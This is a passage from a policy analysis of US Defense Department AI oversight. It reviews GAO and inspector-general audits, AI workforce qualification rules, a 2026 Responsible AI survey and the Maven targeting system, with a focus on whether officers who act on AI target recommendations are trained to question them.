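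The review made four recommendations, one for department-wide buying guidance and one for each of the three military departments. All four allow officials to draw on the companies' factors "as appropriate". Officials could therefore include the warning about automation bias in a buyer's handbook, and it could eventually appear in a contract, but they could also leave it out.

The department and the services agreed with the recommendations, but progress has been slow. GAO lists the recommendation for department-wide guidance as partially addressed and the other three as open. Those three apply only after the department issues its guidance, so each service has a reason to wait. The Navy expected to update its guidance within 90 days of a new CDAO strategy, and the Air Force expected to finish by January 2026. GAO last posted updates on the four recommendations between November 2024 and May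 2025.

GAO's later review, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), dealt more directly with actual systems. Between October 2024 and April 2026, the auditors examined 13 purchases at four agencies, along with 44 related contracts and agreements. They chose the Department of Defense's four purchases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities: an Air Force chatbot, an Army project to build AI infrastructure, software to improve targeting for a new Army combat vehicle, and Maven. The auditors chose the 13 for variety, so their findings can't be generalized to all federal AI purchases.

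Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that the department first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as fast as possible. As a result, they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. They have since begun adding performance measures to follow-on contracts to compare what vendors deliver with what users need. These measures should give analysts better software, but they set no standard for the analysts themselves. GAO describes Maven as a system that identifies potential targets "for people to assess". The audit covered buying methods, the problems buyers face and whether agencies share what they learn, so how those people learn to assess targets was outside its scope.

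An example from disaster relief shows why sharing lessons could matter to users. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a model that assesses building damage from aerial images. Its officials noticed that the model did not reliably distinguish between types of dwelling, and they expected errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but did not document the problem. GAO warned that colleagues using the same contract elsewhere might not benefit from what the officials had learned. The agency has since retired the model. A staff officer who reviews machine detections also needs to know where the software fails, and could miss that information if earlier users did not record it.

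GAO's recommendation would preserve some of this information, but mainly for buyers. The department would require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases and submit them to a repository run by the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. A lesson about dwellings might improve the next contract, but someone would still have to pass it on to the people looking at the images. The department agreed with the recommendation, which GAO lists as open.

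The auditors discuss training only in connection with buying. Maven officials held a two-day summit on data rights and still wanted more training on intellectual property clauses. Agencies named six areas of difficulty, none of which concerned preparing operators: access to experts, rights to data, slow procedures, unclear requirements, testing and cost. GAO's summary of the White House budget office's guidance includes steps for agencies to test AI before they buy it and monitor it afterwards, but none for training users.

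Under the Pathway, the CDAO was to help develop a more specific aid for buyers, a toolkit with criteria for evaluating AI systems and standard contract language on testing and performance monitoring. In September 2025, more than three years after the Pathway came out, the department reported that the toolkit was still under development.

### GAO's accountability framework

In June 2021, GAO published an AI accountability framework that auditors could apply to AI users. It contains 31 practices under four principles: governance, data, performance and monitoring. GAO developed the framework from a forum of experts from government, industry and nonprofit organizations, a literature review, and interviews. Program officials and other specialists then checked the practices independently. Each practice comes with questions to consider and procedures for auditors, including which documents to collect,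 what to look for in them and whom to interview.

The workforce practice is to recruit, develop and retain people with skills in the "design, development, deployment, assessment, and monitoring of AI systems". It does not mention skills in using them. GAO illustrated the practice with a quotation from a national commission about the shortage of people to buy, build and field AI. The accompanying questions are broader. One is how the organization assesses whether personnel have the skills, training and knowledge to fulfil their assigned responsibilities. If an auditor treated the staff officer's review of the list as part of deploying or monitoring the software, the procedures would include checking the officer's job description, training program and certifications.

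The practice on human supervision fits the officer better. Managers should decide before deployment how much supervision a system needs, with more of it where the output could have serious consequences, and then write procedures for it. GAO borrows three categories from a Singaporean framework:

- With a **human in the loop**, the software only recommends and a person makes the decision, as when a doctor considers a suggested cancer treatment.
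- With a **human on the loop**, a person monitors the system and can take over, as a driver can change a route chosen by satellite navigation.
- With a **human out of the loop**, the system acts without the option of human override, as some software does when it finds and repairs its own security flaws.

An officer who works from a ranked list of targets is in the loop. To check how that works in practice, an auditor would collect the supervision procedures, the test plans and an assessment of how work is divided between people and software. The auditor would also interview test users and ask whether the organization follows its own procedures. In a targeting cell, the audit could find that each officer has 30 seconds per target, or that the written procedure requires a second image that nobody has time to open.

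Under the supervision practice, the auditor assesses whether the software gives the person "accurate and interpretable information", but no step measures whether the person interprets it correctly. A well-designed screen could pass even if an untrained officer using it approved the wrong building. The framework is therefore better suited to auditing procedures and workload than competence. To examine competence, an auditor would have to combine this practice with the questions on workforce skills.

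The four reviews since 2022 contain 14 recommendations to the department, but none is to train or qualify operators or to test their judgment. The most closely related material in each of the five reviews is as follows.

| Review | Operator training and qualification | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| DoD Office of Inspector General, 2020 | The background lists AI training among the strategy's aims; the summary of findings and recommendations has nothing on operators | The auditors credit the center with adopting ethical principles |
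| GAO, 2022 | A recommendation covers users of a development platform, but not their training | A recommendation tells the department to consider the framework's governance practices |
| GAO, 2023 | One company favors making users aware of automation bias | Companies discuss human oversight; the recommendations concern buying guidance |
| DoD Office of Inspector General, 2024 | Nothing on either, though the background mentions the strategy's call for an educated workforce | A footnote names the five ethical principles but does not discuss judgment |
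| GAO, 2026 | Training for buyers only | The description of Maven mentions people who assess targets |

The framework played only a small part in these reviews. The inspector general's 2020 audit came before it, and the 2024 evaluators did not list it among their criteria. In the 2023 purchasing review, GAO applied many of the framework's concepts and cited the need for human supervision procedures, but it was comparing buying guidance with companies' advice, which did not require observing anyone supervising a system. The 2026 purchasing review mentions the framework only as background.

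GAO came closest to holding the department to the framework in 2022, when it recommended that future AI strategies take account of the governance practices, including the one on workforce. GAO closed the recommendation after the 2023 strategy came out, saying that the strategy included the framework's four principles and that the department had given components direction on carrying it out. In its explanation, GAO mentioned data, governance, performance and monitoring, but not user training or procedures for supervising a system.

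## The audit of the AI workforce, and who it leaves out

Those reviews dealt mainly with documents and contracts, but GAO has also audited the AI workforce. In December 2023, it reported that the Department of Defense could not fully identify who was in that workforce or which positions required AI skills. By then the department had written descriptions of five AI jobs. They cover people who build, test, oversee and promote AI, but not staff officers who act on its recommendations.

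### Whom the auditors asked

The House Armed Services Committee called for the audit in its report on the fiscal 2022 defense bill, and GAO conducted it from January 2022 to December 2023. The auditors asked how the department recruited AI personnel, whether it had defined and identified its AI workforce, and whether its plans for that workforce were consistent.

All three questions stemmed from a shortage of specialists. In 2021 a national commission had called the department's lack of AI talent one of the greatest obstacles to being ready for AI by 2025. The department's recruiting tools included faster hiring, higher pay and, in the Air Force, up to $30,000 toward student loans in return for three years' service. These may attract data scientists, but they don't train a serving officer who has just received new targeting software.

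The auditors reviewed laws, strategies and plans, and interviewed officials from headquarters offices, all five military services and the Office of Personnel Management, which sets job classifications for federal civilians. They also interviewed officials from six organizations where AI was important: the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Army Research Laboratory, an Air Force partnership with MIT, the National Security Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Air Force's intelligence element. GAO cautions that these six can't represent the whole department. They mostly do research or intelligence work, and none is a combatant command, although the combatant commands run the operations in which officers act on ranked targets.

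Some of the audit's figures come from earlier work by the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In September 2021 the center analyzed interviews with 16 organizations in the department. Eleven had not begun a workforce strategy and gave the lack of a definition of the AI workforce as a reason. They may have had other reasons, and the missing definition would also have been a convenient reason for an organization with little interest in such a strategy.

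The center then surveyed 110 civilians who had identified themselves as doing AI work, and 93 (85%) replied. About a quarter were operations researchers, and smaller groups included computer scientists, meteorologists and information technology specialists. GAO points out that the results can't be generalized because the 110 had in effect selected themselves. The survey also left out military personnel, though an officer who checks a ranked list between other duties probably wouldn't have volunteered as doing AI work anyway.

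For its analysis, the center defined AI talent as people able to do work that would "advance, maintain, and/or execute" AI capabilities. "Execute" might have covered people who run the software in an operation. The department never formally adopted the definition.

### The five AI work roles

The department instead described its AI workforce through work roles, each a set of tasks and the knowledge, skills and abilities they require. In September 2022 it added five AI roles to the Cyber Workforce Framework, its catalogue of cyber jobs. Officials had held eight focus groups with AI and data experts from 14 organizations, which may help explain why the roles resemble the experts' own jobs.

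GAO gives a short definition of each role. DoD Cyber Exchange's *Core KSATs* lists the detailed tasks and knowledge.

| Work role and code | What the person does | Closest connection to the staff officer |
|---|---|---|
| AI/Machine Learning Specialist (623) | Designs, develops and modifies AI applications | Might build the model that ranks the targets |
| AI Test and Evaluation Specialist (672) | Tests whether AI is robust, secure and trustworthy, and reports concerns to leaders | Tests how users interact with the software |
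| AI Risk and Ethics Specialist (733) | Educates people who develop AI, and assesses its technical and societal risks | Helps find ways for users to report concerns about the ethical principles |
| AI Adoption Specialist (753) | Supports the users of AI | Finds or writes training materials |
| AI Innovation Leader (902) | Sets an organization's AI vision and leads its policy and doctrine | Helps decide how the organization will use the software |

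The AI Adoption Specialist is the role closest to the officer. The specialist promotes awareness of AI's benefits and limitations and looks for ways to motivate people to adopt it. A good specialist could teach the officer a great deal. But the framework only specifies what the specialist must know. It doesn't say what the officer must learn, and no rule requires the officer to meet the specialist.

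The officer's job depends on "skill in analyzing the output from machine learning models." The framework lists that skill as a core item for the specialist who builds the models, but not for the specialist who supports users.

Descriptions of the AI workforce often blur this distinction. Defense One's *Who is an AI worker?* (2023), a news report on the audit, describes the AI workforce as the one "needed to operate the new tools", although none of the five roles is an operator. DoD CIO's *Cyber Workforce Management* more accurately describes data and AI personnel as those who "drive and support" capabilities that give decision-makers an advantage.

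The background chapter of GAO's audit describes AI that advises operators where to move troops or which weapon is best placed to respond to a threat, and it counts users among the people with a stake in how AI is developed. But GAO's criteria were the department's 2018 goal of "cultivating a leading AI workforce" and the department's rules for workforce planning. By those criteria, the five roles were progress, and GAO pressed the department to finish the work. It did not ask why the new roles lacked the category for end users that the 2020 education strategy had included.

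### What a code does

Each work role has a three-digit code, which the department records in its personnel systems for every position that involves the work. DoD's *Identification, Tracking, and Reporting of Cyberspace Workforce Requirements* (2021) sets out the rules for this. A position can have up to three codes. The codes belong to the position, so the next person to fill that position must meet the same requirements.

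Organizations use codes first for counting. *DOD 8140 Deep Dive* (Isnor, 2026), a briefing by an official who works on the cyber workforce, describes a platform that draws on ten personnel systems to calculate vacancy rates, turnover and time to hire. Without codes, organizations had to improvise. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that managers and others there could find AI personnel through informal word searches of personnel records. The Air Force had six markers for enlisted personnel with AI experience or training.

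A code also obliges the person in the position to qualify. The rules are in DoD's *Cyberspace Workforce Qualification and Management Program* (2023), usually cited as Manual 8140.03, which sets three stages:

1. **Foundational qualification**, within nine months of assignment. The person completes an approved education program, training program or professional certification. Experience can replace these in limited cases.
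2. **On-the-job qualification**, within 12 months of assignment. The person shows that they can do the work, normally after a period of formal supervision. Assessors may use simulated environments.
3. **Continuing development**, from the following fiscal year. The person spends at least 20 hours a year keeping up to date.

Service members and civilian employees who haven't yet qualified may do the work only under the direct supervision of a qualified person. Those who miss the deadlines must give up the duties unless a senior official grants a waiver. A waiver normally lasts no more than six months, and officials can't grant two in a row. In an emergency during a combat deployment, the six months start only when the person returns.

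This is a full qualification requirement, stricter than the operator certification in Directive 3000.09, which sets no deadline or performance standard. Under a similar rule, the staff officer would review targets beside a qualified colleague and would have to prove competent on simulated detections within a year or stop doing the job. The combat exception would weaken the rule in wartime, when the target lists are longest. But using AI does not make the officer subject to any of these requirements, because no AI work role describes the job.

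### Unfinished steps

Even the specialists were not yet subject to a working system in 2023. The CDAO had identified five steps still to take:

- Enter the role codes in personnel systems.
- Decide which tasks and knowledge in each role are essential.
- Give the CDAO a vote on the board that governs the framework.
- Update two policy documents on the cyber workforce.
- Set the qualifications for each AI role.

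The CDAO had told other offices what they might have to do but had not assigned them the work. Only the policy update had an estimated completion date, January 2025. Department documents described the data systems as ready to accept the codes, so technology was apparently not the obstacle. The manual, issued that February, set deadlines for five branches of the cyber workforce but none for data and AI personnel.

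According to Isnor, people in data and AI roles now have until 15 February 2028 to complete the foundational stage, more than five years after the department created the AI roles. His schedule appears to leave them out of the annual qualification reports until the cycle that begins in October 2027, and to start reports on their on-the-job qualification a year later. The 214 government courses that he counts as qualifying are for the information technology, cybersecurity and "enabler" branches, the last of which includes managers, lawyers and trainers. DoD CIO's *DoD 8140 Supplemental Guidance* (2025), which lists ways to qualify, names the same three branches.

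### The principles as required knowledge

The framework requires people in certain roles to know the five ethical principles. Item 7020 is "Knowledge of DoD AI Ethical Principles" and lists all five. According to DoD Cyber Exchange, it is a core item for all five AI roles and for data officers, who oversee an organization's data policies.

The principles are an "additional" item for four other roles: data analysts, data architects, data scientists and the specialists who run data pipelines. Under DoD (2025) guidance, additional items are optional and have little or no effect on how well someone does the job. A data scientist could therefore qualify without studying the principles.

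An approved training course needs to cover only 70% of a role's core content, so the foundational stage can omit even a core item. The on-the-job stage should fill that gap, since it must cover everything pertinent to the role. But the requirement is for knowledge, and someone who can name the five principles may still be poor at applying them. The AI Risk and Ethics Specialist has a more practical duty, to measure whether AI tools comply with the principles, but this does not assess the people using the tools.

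The framework also contains jobs much closer to the staff officer's. Isnor's chart of work roles includes a joint targeting analyst and an all-source intelligence analyst, but DoD Cyber Exchange lists item 7020 for neither. A targeting analyst could therefore hold a coded position that requires a qualification, and work with AI every day, without having to know the principles. Both roles belong to the cyber workforce, so an officer who plans air strikes may not hold a coded position at all.

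The Traceable principle covers all "relevant personnel", but the people the framework requires to know the principles are mostly technical experts and those who manage or support their work.

### The department's objections

The department partially agreed with all three of GAO's recommendations. GAO wanted the CDAO to assign responsibility for the remaining steps and set a timeline for them. It also wanted the under secretary for personnel and readiness to align the department's Human Capital Operating Plan, which covers its civilian workforce, with its broader plans.

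Officials objected that GAO had confused work roles with occupational series, the government's job categories for civilian employees. They also thought GAO had the steps in the wrong order. GAO replied that it had relied on the government's own guidance and that the department had not explained the supposed confusion.

However, GAO did change the wording in a way that matters for users. Its August 2023 draft gave examples of the remaining steps, including "determining the scope of the AI workforce", which would have been a natural point to decide whether that workforce includes people who act on AI output. The department proposed a rewrite that left out this example and listed guidance, qualifications and coding instead. GAO removed all the examples from the final version to let the department decide what remained to be done. The department must still "fully define" its AI workforce, but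 it could do so without considering users.

CDAO officials also told GAO that they didn't want to complete the definition until the Office of Personnel Management had finished its own work, because the department wanted its definition to match. A 2020 law gave that office until June 2022 to create or update an occupational series for positions whose primary duties relate to AI. The office concluded that AI work was spread across too many occupations for a new series to be useful, so it decided to issue guidance on classifying the work instead.

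GAO answered that the department could start on its own steps in the meantime, since the personnel office expected to finish by September 2023 and the department's policy update alone might take until January 2025. The personnel office missed that date, and its guidance was still under review at the end of 2023. The delay makes GAO's forecast look optimistic but strengthens its case against waiting, because entering codes for five roles that the department had already approved did not depend on a new civilian job category.

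Waiting for the guidance would not have helped the staff officer either, because it would help agencies classify federal civilian jobs that involve AI work, and the services classify military personnel with their own codes. The officer's primary duty is targeting, no matter how much of that work now involves AI.

### The recommendations since 2023

The department sent GAO a plan of action in August 2024. To address the recommendation on responsibility, it promised new guidance establishing chief digital and AI officers within components, which would help identify the AI workforce. Components would also name managers to plan for civilian data and AI staff. The department expected to finish by the end of March 2027, and GAO lists the recommendation as open.

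The recommendation on a timeline is also open. The department planned to code the roles for its "emerging AI workforce" by September 2026 but said it needed more money to carry out the recommendation fully. Whether the department met that date is unclear. When GAO last posted an update, in September 2025, the department had provided nothing further. In October 2026, GAO asked Congress to consider directing the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

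In his March 2026 briefing, Isnor estimates that the three branches then reporting on qualifications made up about 90% of the people in the framework, so the other four, including data and AI, together made up only about 10%. This suggests that the department either had few AI specialists or had not yet coded many of them.

GAO considers the planning recommendation partially addressed. The plan for fiscal 2024 and 2025 included pilot programs to recruit AI talent, with targets such as more applications from qualified candidates and faster hiring. The department's plans still used inconsistent terms for the workforce. The hiring targets do not measure whether anyone already using AI has learned to question it.

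### Do users belong in the AI workforce?

There is a good case for leaving users out of the AI workforce. The department needs to know where it is short of machine learning engineers, and it could not learn this from a category that also contained everyone who uses GenAI.mil. A pilot relies on radar without belonging to the workforce that designs it. User training also depends on the system, which is the main argument for leaving it to components. The manual follows the same logic for specialists, with components running the on-the-job stage and able to add requirements for a specific system.

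On this view, GAO audited the right group, and the officer's service and the office that runs the software are responsible for preparing the staff officer. But the argument works only if the services and those offices train users and record that training. The audit provides no evidence that they do, because GAO did not examine training on individual systems. Finishing the five steps would not provide that evidence either, because the department could enter every AI code correctly and still not know how many people act on AI recommendations or how many of them have had any training.

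The department could fill this gap without calling users AI workers, for example by adding a little AI knowledge to existing roles. Isnor describes a planned update to the framework that would require people in every work role to know the principles of "zero trust", a security approach in which a network keeps checking its users and devices instead of trusting them once they are inside. The department could similarly require people in targeting and intelligence roles to know AI's limitations, although this would not reach officers outside the cyber workforce.

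A marker for training on a specific system would cover more of them. The Air Force uses markers to record experience or training that its personnel system would otherwise lose, and a service could create one for officers who have qualified on Maven. The service would still decide what to teach. A commander could compare the markers with the list of active accounts to find users who had not qualified.

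## GAO's 2026 survey of ten military components

How well users are prepared depends largely on the particular system, and the workforce audit did not examine individual systems. GAO came closer to doing so in October 2026, when it reported on whether the department was carrying out Responsible AI. Its auditors asked ten components how they applied the approach to one AI use each. According to EconoTimes' news report on the review, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, four respondents said that no requirements for their case matched the Responsible AI tenets. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks, and three did not know whether the system's outputs would be continuously monitored.

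### Ten components, one case each

GAO surveyed all five of the department's military services, two combatant commands (Cyber Command and Special Operations Command) and three agencies (the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency). The list comes from Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the review at length. None of the six AI-focused organizations in the earlier workforce audit was a combatant command. The survey did not include Central Command, which led US operations against Iran.

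Each component answered the survey about one "use case", a scenario in which an organization uses AI. Examples included agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little direction, and automatic target recognition, which picks out likely targets in sensor data. Target recognition produces the kind of output that the staff officer reviews.

The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, within an audit that lasted from September 2024 to October 2026. GAO's case summaries include information up to March 2026, but the components answered the survey before the department launched GenAI.mil or issued its January 2026 strategy. The components were also describing their own systems, and an official's survey answer is weaker evidence than a training record or a test result.

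### The answers by tenet

The deputy secretary's 2021 memorandum set out the six tenets. EconoTimes explicitly links only the answers on oversight to a tenet, so the table matches the other answers to tenets by subject.

| Tenet | What the department set out to do | What components answered |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Set up oversight in each component and across the department | All ten had taken at least one step; nine had established or begun to establish oversight bodies in guidance, and seven had taken steps on oversight activities |
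| Warfighter trust | Educate and train people, and test systems with real-time monitoring and user feedback | Seven said that outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment; three did not know |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Provide tools and guidance for managing risk throughout a system's life | Six said their offices had identified operational risks; four said they had not |
| Requirements validation | Write Responsible AI into the requirements for AI systems | Four said that no requirements for their case matched the tenets |
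| Responsible AI ecosystem | Work with industry, universities and allies | The Air Force said that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency |
| AI workforce | Recruit, train and keep a workforce prepared for Responsible AI | Neither EconoTimes nor Bot Mutiny gives a figure |

Components did best on governance, where they can make progress by issuing guidance. Nine of the ten had established an oversight body or begun to establish one, but only seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities. Even a working body might review a targeting system thoroughly without asking who had learned to use it.

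The answers on requirements are more worrying. In defense purchasing, a requirement states what a system must do or what must come with it, and contractors and testers work from it. A requirement based on the tenet on warfighter trust might oblige the developer to make the software display the model's confidence in each detection, or to deliver a course with the software. If the four respondents were right, their systems had no requirements that matched the tenets.

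The four systems may still have been safe, and their users may have been trained. A unit can arrange good training without a requirement, but that training may end when the person who arranged it is reassigned. The other six respondents' systems may have had matching requirements that did not concern users. For example, a rule on the quality of training data could match a tenet without preparing anyone to question a result.

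Operational risks are much of what a good course should teach the officer. For target recognition, they might include snow, decoys or a landscape missing from the training images. An instructor who doesn't know these risks can explain how to operate the system but not when to distrust it. Respondents answered for their own offices, however, so a developer or test organization may have identified risks in some of the four cases where the office had not.

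The totals also don't show whether the same components reported several of these problems. Depending on the overlap, between four and all ten of the cases had at least one of three problems: no matching requirements, no risks identified by the office, or uncertainty about monitoring. If only four did, the department could concentrate on a few neglected programs, but if all ten did, it would need a remedy for a general problem.

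### Monitoring and the training of users

Software that performed well in testing can get worse in service because the terrain, the weather or the enemy's behavior changes, or because the developer updates the model. Continuous monitoring could reveal, for instance, that a model had begun to label fuel trucks as missile launchers. The unit could then warn its officers and revise their training. Without monitoring, officers might keep relying on a list of an older version's weaknesses.

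The seven positive answers were about what would happen after deployment, so some may describe plans rather than current practice. The three respondents who did not know may have been the wrong people to ask, but their answers are still a poor sign, because a component would presumably have chosen someone familiar with the case to respond.

Even good monitoring of a model's outputs would miss some failures of human judgment. Suppose a model is wrong about one target in ten every month. The officers might catch most of its errors in January but accept most of them in June, after a long run of correct detections had led them to trust it. The model's error rate would be the same in both months, so to notice the change, the unit would have to record what each officer accepted or rejected and compare those decisions with what was really there.

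The tenet also covers education and training, which concern the officer most directly. EconoTimes and Bot Mutiny do not report how many of the ten components trained the users of their systems, or to what standard. The answers on requirements, risks and monitoring don't show this either, because a component could have identified every serious risk and never told the officers, or could run an excellent course for a system with no matching requirements.

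Counting the components that offer training would not show whether users had reached a standard either. A respondent could truthfully say that users receive training if they had watched a vendor's video, attended a two-week course or passed an examination on simulated targets, but only the examination would show that they had reached a standard.

Two components described obstacles that would affect the content of a course. The Air Force reported that partners' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or characteristics. An instructor who can't find out where a model's training images came from will struggle to predict where it will fail. Testing the model on Air Force images would reveal many of its errors without access to the vendor's data, but testing takes time and finds only the failures that testers think to look for.

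The Marine Corps responded that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. Much of the software that helps find targets runs on classified networks. If the project team can't use the tools there, it has to identify the software's weaknesses some other way before anyone can explain them to the staff officer.

### What ten cases can show about 378

CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, but that the true number was probably higher and they were seeking more information. GAO cautions that its ten cases can't show how common any finding is across the department.

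Ten cases would be too few to estimate the share precisely even if GAO had drawn them at random from the 378. If four of the ten had no requirements that matched the tenets, the true share could, at the usual 95% level of confidence, be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, or about 46 to 279 of the 378 cases. An undercount of the total would hardly affect those percentages, because the precision of a small random sample depends mostly on its size. To estimate the share to within ten percentage points, GAO would have needed about 77 cases chosen at random.

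Even with only ten cases, a random sample with this result would have been strong evidence that the problem was not rare. If only one case in twenty lacked matching requirements, a random draw of ten would include four or more such cases about once in a thousand tries.

But the ten cases were not a random sample. GAO took one from each component, so a component with a hundred AI projects counted as much as one with five. If components picked their own cases, they would have had reason to offer well-run projects, which would make four in ten too high an estimate. A preference for new or unusual technology would make it too low, because experimental projects often start before anyone has written full requirements.

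According to their own officials, four components had AI projects whose requirements did not match the tenets three years after the department published the Pathway. This shows that the department's policy does not automatically become a requirement for each system. The survey can't show whether the Army does better than the Navy, since one project can't represent either service, or whether the department is improving.

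### The unfinished lines of effort

The Pathway's 64 lines of effort give a broader measure of progress because they cover the whole department. In April 2026, nearly four years after the Pathway's publication, CDAO records listed 29 of the 64 (about 45%) as unfinished.

Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), another blog post on the review, compares this figure with targets in the department's fiscal 2025 management plan. The department aimed to complete 56% of the lines by the end of fiscal 2024, 76% by the end of fiscal 2025 and 84% by the end of fiscal 2026.

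By April 2026, the department was still just short of its September 2024 target and about 14 lines behind its September 2025 target. To reach the last target on time, it needed to finish about 19 more lines in roughly five months, after finishing 35 in almost four years.

The total doesn't show how far the training of users has progressed, because the 29 unfinished lines could include all of that work or none of it. Some lines are also much easier than others. CDAO officials told GAO that one of the first lines completed called for components to designate or hire people to lead their work on Responsible AI. A component could do that by adding a duty to someone's job, whereas teaching thousands of officers to recognize a model's mistakes would take years and a good deal of money.

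Completing a line may not have changed much in practice either. According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO found that the CDAO tracked whether offices completed their lines but had no metrics for how they implemented Responsible AI itself. One metric for users might be the share of active accounts on a targeting system held by people who have passed an examination on it. Another might be the share of planted errors that officers catch in an exercise. Either would be better evidence of the staff officer's training than the completion of another guidance document.

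Components also have considerable freedom to decide how much to do. The department's 2023 AI strategy directs them to implement it according to their missions, the relevant laws and their "self-assessed maturity levels". This makes sense for organizations as different as a research agency and an army, but a component with little interest in training users could rate itself as not yet ready, and an auditor would struggle to prove otherwise.

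### The lapse of the working council

When components train their own users, they need a way to learn from one another. The Responsible AI Working Council, the department's permanent forum for officials who work on Responsible AI, was supposed to provide one. The 2021 memorandum created the council, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, a period that included most of GAO's survey.

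CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on managing AI risk. Those may have been reasonable priorities, since the department was about to give chatbots to nearly its whole workforce. But they did not obviously rule out the other work, because a council of officials from across the department would have been a natural place to ask how components planned to prepare people for the new tools.

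Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that "would have benefited from collaboration", as Bot Mutiny quotes the review. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work under the Pathway. Air Force officials, who were building their own governance structure, had trouble obtaining other components' practices. The Joint Staff was not one of the ten components surveyed, so these are not the same four as the respondents without matching requirements.

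These two examples are modest evidence of harm. The officials described difficulty and delay, but no system failures or user mistakes. Still, the Air Force example shows how a federated approach can waste effort. If the Army has already worked out how to teach officers about an image model's errors, the Air Force shouldn't have to start again. But without a regular meeting, an Air Force official has to know whom to call to learn about the Army's work.

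The council has resumed its meetings, but it still has no charter setting out its roles, responsibilities or how often it should meet. GAO warned that it could lapse again. A charter would give members a schedule to cite when other work got in the way, and it would give auditors a standard to apply if the meetings stopped again. It would not guarantee useful meetings, and the CDAO has faced years of uncertainty about its authority despite having a charter.

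### Seven vacant posts

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division was supposed to speed up AI adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and to reduce policy and regulatory barriers. A 2023 memorandum authorized ten positions for Responsible AI, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 the office had filled only three. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) also reports this figure.

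Components are responsible for their own systems, so the department never intended the division to supervise all 378 use cases closely. Three people could not have done so, at 126 cases each, and a full staff of ten would still have had about 38 each. The vacancies matter more for work that only a central office is likely to do, such as writing common guidance, maintaining tools and checking whether components have finished their tasks. They may help explain why the CDAO could count completed lines but had no measure of their effect, although GAO's findings don't establish that link.

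CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff while the office was restructuring. In August 2025 the department had put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of the CDAO, which had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary and, through the deputy, to the secretary.

The new arrangement could bring the office closer to the engineers who develop and test AI. It may also make a rule for users harder to get. A different under secretary, the one for personnel and readiness, sets training policy, and the CDAO no longer reports directly to the official who could settle a disagreement between the two.

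Two other CDAO branches have plans that could help. The Policy Branch is using policy "sandboxes", where several agencies compare AI use cases with existing policy to find gaps, risks, and problems with safety or performance. If one of those cases involved targeting software, the exercise could reveal that no rule requires its users to qualify. The Capabilities and Development Branch plans to collect lessons from Responsible AI tools and practices and share them across the department. This would usefully overlap with the council's work if someone passed the lessons on to the people who run courses.

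### What GAO recommended

GAO recommended that the secretary of defense have the CDAO issue a charter defining the working council's roles, responsibilities and meeting schedule, and address the Responsible AI Division's workforce needs. The department agreed with both recommendations by email. EconoTimes reported in late October that GAO listed both as open and had set no date for completing them.

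"Workforce" here means the staff of one division, which is even narrower than its meaning in the 2023 audit. The department could fill all seven vacancies without training any users. The charter is somewhat more promising because the department could use it to make user training a standing item for the council, though GAO's recommendation does not require that.

GAO also said Congress should consider directing the department to carry out older recommendations on collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026. Unlike GAO, Congress can order the department to act, and a statutory deadline would be harder to avoid than a promise in a corrective action plan.

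Such a law could settle which offices are responsible for AI and make the department finish identifying its specialists. It would not necessarily help the staff officer, because the older recommendations don't call for users to be trained or tested. Congress would have to add that requirement.

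## Reviews of particular systems and the people who operate them

A review of one system can examine its users more closely than a survey of whole components. The most relevant review for the staff officer is an evaluation of Maven that two inspectors general finished in February 2026, but the full report is classified. Reviewers have published much more about two longer-established groups, drone pilots and Patriot missile crews.

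### Maven

Maven began in April 2017 as a Pentagon intelligence project to speed up the analysis of surveillance video. Its software finds and tracks objects and people in still images as well as video. In December 2022, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over the part of Maven that works with imagery and maps, and the CDAO took over the rest. The staff officer may depend on both parts, so even a thorough review of NGA's part could miss some of what the officer needs to know.

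In September 2024 the inspectors general of the department and of NGA said they would examine how effectively NGA had integrated Maven into its own operations and fielded it to the rest of the department. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2024) does not mention training. The inspectors general issued their report on 10 February 2026, 18 days before the strike on the school in Minab. The DoD office has not released a redacted version, although anyone can file a freedom-of-information request.

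The NGA Office of Inspector General published a short unclassified summary in its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The evaluators found that NGA had made significant progress and had fielded Maven in accordance with the department's policies. NGA had also promoted awareness of Maven and begun using it operationally across its analytic workforce and the combatant commands. But it had no formal process for deciding which AI capabilities to develop first, or for standardizing and sustaining them.

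The evaluators considered that weakness outside the scope of their work, but it led to their only recommendation. They called for a documented process for integrating and fielding Maven's AI, with milestones, a plan for sustaining it, and a way to submit, rank and answer requests for new capabilities. Such a process could help the staff officer indirectly, because a unit that noticed the software mislabeling fuel trucks would know where to report the problem and have some idea of when to expect a fix.

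The public entry for the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* lists one open recommendation but withholds its text as classified. NGA's inspector general has published the substance of that recommendation elsewhere, though the entry does not mention this.

The favorable findings reveal little about users. Compliance with policy is a weak test of user training when the policies don't require people who act on Maven's output to qualify. Awareness and operational use measure adoption, and both could rise while analysts accepted more wrong detections. The summary mentions training once, in a background passage that says Maven's new status as a permanent program lets NGA apply its expertise to algorithms, "scenario-based training, and development". It is unclear whether this refers to training people or models.

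The public therefore can't tell whether the evaluators looked at training, how many analysts had completed a course, or how often analysts caught the software's mistakes. The full report may contain all of this information, and it could also confirm or correct the claim by Probasco and colleagues that an NGA program was an early leader in certifying users.

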